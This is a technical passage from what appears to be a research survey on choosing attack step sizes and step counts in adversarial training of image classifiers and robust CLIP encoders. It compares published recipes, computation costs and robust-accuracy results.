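The clearest evidence against using a single step size is that the best one changes with the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues tuned N-FGSM on PathMNIST with the size of its random noise held fixed. Accuracy under PGD was 18.84% with a step of 8/255, 27.61% with 6/255 and 37.08% with 4/255. On CIFAR-10, reducing the step from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy under PGD from 48.73% to 39.84%. A step size that suits one dataset can therefore lower accuracy on the other by about nine points or more, even at the same budget.

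The results of FGSM training also depend on the architecture. On TinyImageNet, plain FGSM training with a step of 8/255 left a PreActResNet-18 with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. A SENet-18 trained the same way reached 14.21%, close to the 14.66% from two-step PGD training. A small vision transformer trained with full-size FGSM steps also avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST it reached only 8.02%, compared with 43.09% from two-step PGD training.

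These results favour a step size that varies with the data and the network. The case for varying it between images is weaker because ATAS did badly in later tests, and the evidence for varying it during training comes mostly from the step sizes that APART happened to learn. The results mainly concern how large a single step can safely be, and a well-chosen single step is no substitute for several smaller ones. On PathMNIST, two PGD steps of 4/255 gave 5.3 points more robust accuracy than SORA, with 50% more computation.

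Going from two PGD steps to ten raised robust accuracy by another 9.9 points on PathMNIST but only 3.9 on CIFAR-10. The curvature argument predicts a larger gain on PathMNIST, but some of the gain may come from total travel, which also grew from ε to 2.5ε on both datasets.

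## Step sizes in published training recipes

In published recipes, the most common attack step size is a quarter of the budget, and the steps usually total well over the budget. The pattern goes back to the 2017 CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues, which takes seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Later papers have mostly kept the step size and raised the number of steps to ten.

The two ratios for the 2017 recipe are

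$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}=\frac{2}{8}=0.25,\qquad \frac{N\alpha}{\varepsilon}=\frac{7\times 2}{8}=1.75.$$

A pixel that starts at its original value needs four of the seven 2-unit steps to reach the edge of the box, 8 units away. It can still get there after one early step in the wrong direction, but after two it ends only 6 units from its original value. A random start can put a pixel as far away as the opposite edge, which leaves 16 units to cross when seven steps cover only 14. If no gradient changes sign, one pixel in eight stops short of the edge, by 1 unit on average.

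With ten steps of the same size, every pixel can cross the box, and a pixel that starts in the centre can still reach the edge after three early wrong steps instead of one. The extra steps increase computation by 38% under the N + 1 rule.

### Nine recipes compared

The table adds two recipes from 2025 to those discussed earlier. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) aims to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in image classifiers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adversarially trains a version of the vision-language model InternVL 3.5 that is built on a 20-billion-parameter language model.

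| Recipe | ε | α | N | α/ε | Nα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 2017 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 2017 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Gowal and colleagues, ten-step version, 2020 | 8/255 | 1.8/255 | 10 | 0.22 | 2.23 |
| Zhao and Bagchi, 2025 | 4/255 and 8/255 | ε/4 | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, 2025 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
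| *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, 2025 | 12/255 | 2/255 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| *Robust Alignment*, 2026 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026 | 0.1 and 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, 2026 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Only two of the nine recipes use steps smaller than ε/10, and both use a step size of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. In seven recipes, the step size multiplied by the number of steps exceeds ε. One of the two exceptions is *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, which trains against a much smaller box than its nominal one.

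The other exception, the InternVL recipe, is harder to interpret because of its loss. It uses FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024) to make image encoders robust without labels. An encoder φ turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. FARE trains φ to keep the embedding of a perturbed image z close to the one that the original encoder gives the clean image x:

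$$\min_\phi\; \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

When training begins, φ is still the original encoder, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at z = x. A sign attack would never move from there, so it has to start at a different point.

If the attack starts at a random point in the box, two steps of 2/255 leave 83% of pixels short of the edge, by the earlier arithmetic for random starts. In units of 1/255, the average displacement in the direction of the gradient's sign is

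$$4-\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for } \varepsilon\ge 2,$$

which is 3.0 for a budget of 4 and 3.7 for a budget of 12. Tripling the budget therefore barely strengthens the attack, though it triples the spread of the random noise. The paper compares networks trained with different budgets, so this affects what the comparison means. Two steps of 6/255 would have cost no more and would have let the attack travel the full 12/255.

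### Longer training runs use fewer steps

Practitioners choose the number of attack steps largely by how much compute they have for training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained ΔCLIP, a robust version of CLIP, on images from the web. Training began with small images and two attack steps, and the number of steps increased as the images became larger and fewer. *Robust CLIP* instead fine-tunes an existing encoder for two epochs on ImageNet with ten steps. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies ten steps to two larger encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.

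The table compares these runs with three ImageNet classifiers listed in the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024). The number of images processed includes repeats, so one epoch on ImageNet is about 1.28 million images.

| Training run | Images processed | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP, first stage | 5.12 billion | 2 |
| ΔCLIP, second stage | 512 million | 3 |
| Swin-B classifier | 384 million | 3 |
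| ΔCLIP, third stage | 128 million | 4 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 128 million | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-B classifier | 64 million | 2 |
| FARE fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 | 2.6 million | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, ViT-H/14 | 1.3 million | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, ViT-g/14 | 0.6 million | 10 |

The runs that process at least 64 million images use one to four steps, while the short fine-tuning runs use ten. CIFAR-10 training also fits this pattern, because the dataset has only 50,000 small training images. Even 200 epochs process only 10 million images, so ten steps are practical.

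ViT-g/14, the largest network in the table, has ten steps, while the much smaller ResNet-50 has one. Among the survey's ImageNet classifiers, the larger models tend to have more steps. Swin-L, with 197 million parameters, has three, and ConvNeXt-T, with 29 million, has one.

A rough calculation shows why ΔCLIP didn't use ten steps. If the computation in a pass is proportional to the number of pixels, then by the N + 1 rule, ten steps in every stage would have taken about 3.1 times as much computation as the actual run. That run took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips, so the longer one would have taken about three weeks.

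Fine-tuning fewer weights doesn't make the attack much faster. Zhao and Bagchi report that ordinary fine-tuning of a whole Swin transformer took 2.26 hours, and seven-step adversarial fine-tuning took 13.50. When they trained only the last layer, the times were 0.71 and 11.98 hours. Ordinary training of the last layer needs no gradients for the rest of the network, but an attack on the image has to compute them at every step. Adversarial training of the last layer took about 17 times as long as ordinary training, while the N + 1 rule predicts a factor of 8.

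Very small steps aren't realistic with so few of them, because four steps of ε/10 add up to only 0.4ε. Large-scale training thus uses even fewer steps than the about five large ones that Liu and colleagues recommended in 2020.

The number of steps also rises with the budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues later trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with ΔCLIP as its image encoder. They used three steps for a budget of 4/255 and five for 8/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also uses three steps at 4/255 for this kind of training. By the earlier curvature argument, doubling the budget would require twice as many steps to keep the error a fixed share of the linear gain. The increase from three to five is fairly close to that.

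### Inherited settings and tuned ones

Many of these settings come from earlier papers. Zhao and Bagchi cite Mądry and colleagues for their step of ε/4. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* describes its settings as common ones from previous work, and sets the step to a quarter of the budget for l2 attacks as well.

Training recipes for robust image encoders similarly borrow from *Robust CLIP*. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps FARE's settings, with ten steps at 4/255, and adds image captions to the training signal. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also takes its two-epoch fine-tuning scheme from an earlier paper.

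Reusing earlier settings makes sense when a paper isn't about step size, because it keeps the comparison with earlier methods fair. But five papers that use a step of ε/4 provide much less evidence for it if they copied it than if each tried several sizes and chose it.

*Robust CLIP* chose its settings for ViT-L/14 after experiments on the smaller ViT-B, which assumes that good settings carry over to a larger network. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings for their hardest CIFAR-10 test attack, but none lowered accuracy significantly more than twenty steps of size 2 did. They tested these settings on a network that was already trained, so the results didn't establish the best step size for training.

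*Geometry Is Not Robustness* checked whether it used enough steps by confirming that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. This suggests that more steps of size ε/4 would add little, but smaller steps might still help, as they did in the earlier two-input example.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) is unusual in using smaller steps when it takes more of them. Its ImageNet training uses five steps of 4 or ten steps of 2, which add up to 20 in both cases. Most later recipes keep the step size the same when they add steps.

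Authors with limited computation cut different parts of training. *Robustness in Both Domains* cut weight updates from 20,000 to 10,000 and kept ten attack steps. The InternVL recipe cut the attack steps to two, partly to make training efficient.

### What can a successful recipe show?

A successful recipe shows that its settings can produce a robust network with a known amount of compute. For instance, training with ten attack steps can protect against a far longer attack. *Robust CLIP* used 10,000 iterations of Auto-PGD to try to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as false financial advice. With the FARE encoder trained at a perturbation budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts at the same budget failed. However, forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing any error, so this doesn't show that ten steps are enough for classification.

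A good result with few steps also does not show that more steps would be useless. ΔCLIP trained with two to four steps and FARE with ten, yet under Auto-PGD at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and FARE 35.4%. But ΔCLIP is a larger network and processed about 2,000 times as many images during training. Similarly, in the survey, a ConvNeXt-T trained with one step had 44.4% robust accuracy, while a Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained with three steps had 38.1%, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The architecture could easily have made more difference than the training attack.

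The same problem affects comparisons on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 entries at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, a very large residual network, reaches 75.28%, about 16 points above the best network in Gowal and colleagues' comparison of step counts.

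*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) says the leading entries add images generated by diffusion models, or a loss called TRADES, to standard adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Its training attack usually maximises that penalty instead of the cross-entropy, so the best step size may differ between the two losses.

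Gowal and colleagues gained about half a point by increasing the attack steps from ten to sixteen. A researcher seeking a higher leaderboard rank therefore has good reason to use computation for more data or a larger network first. Half a point would still be a real improvement, but a weak test attack could hide it. For example, one ImageNet network in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* had 52.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 43.8% under 100 steps and 42.0% under 2,000.

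Too few published recipes use steps near ε/8 to show whether ε/8 would train a better network than ε/4. A direct test would train one network with ten steps of ε/4 and another with twenty steps of ε/8, keeping everything else the same, including the total travel of 2.5ε. The second network would take about 1.9 times as much computation to train.
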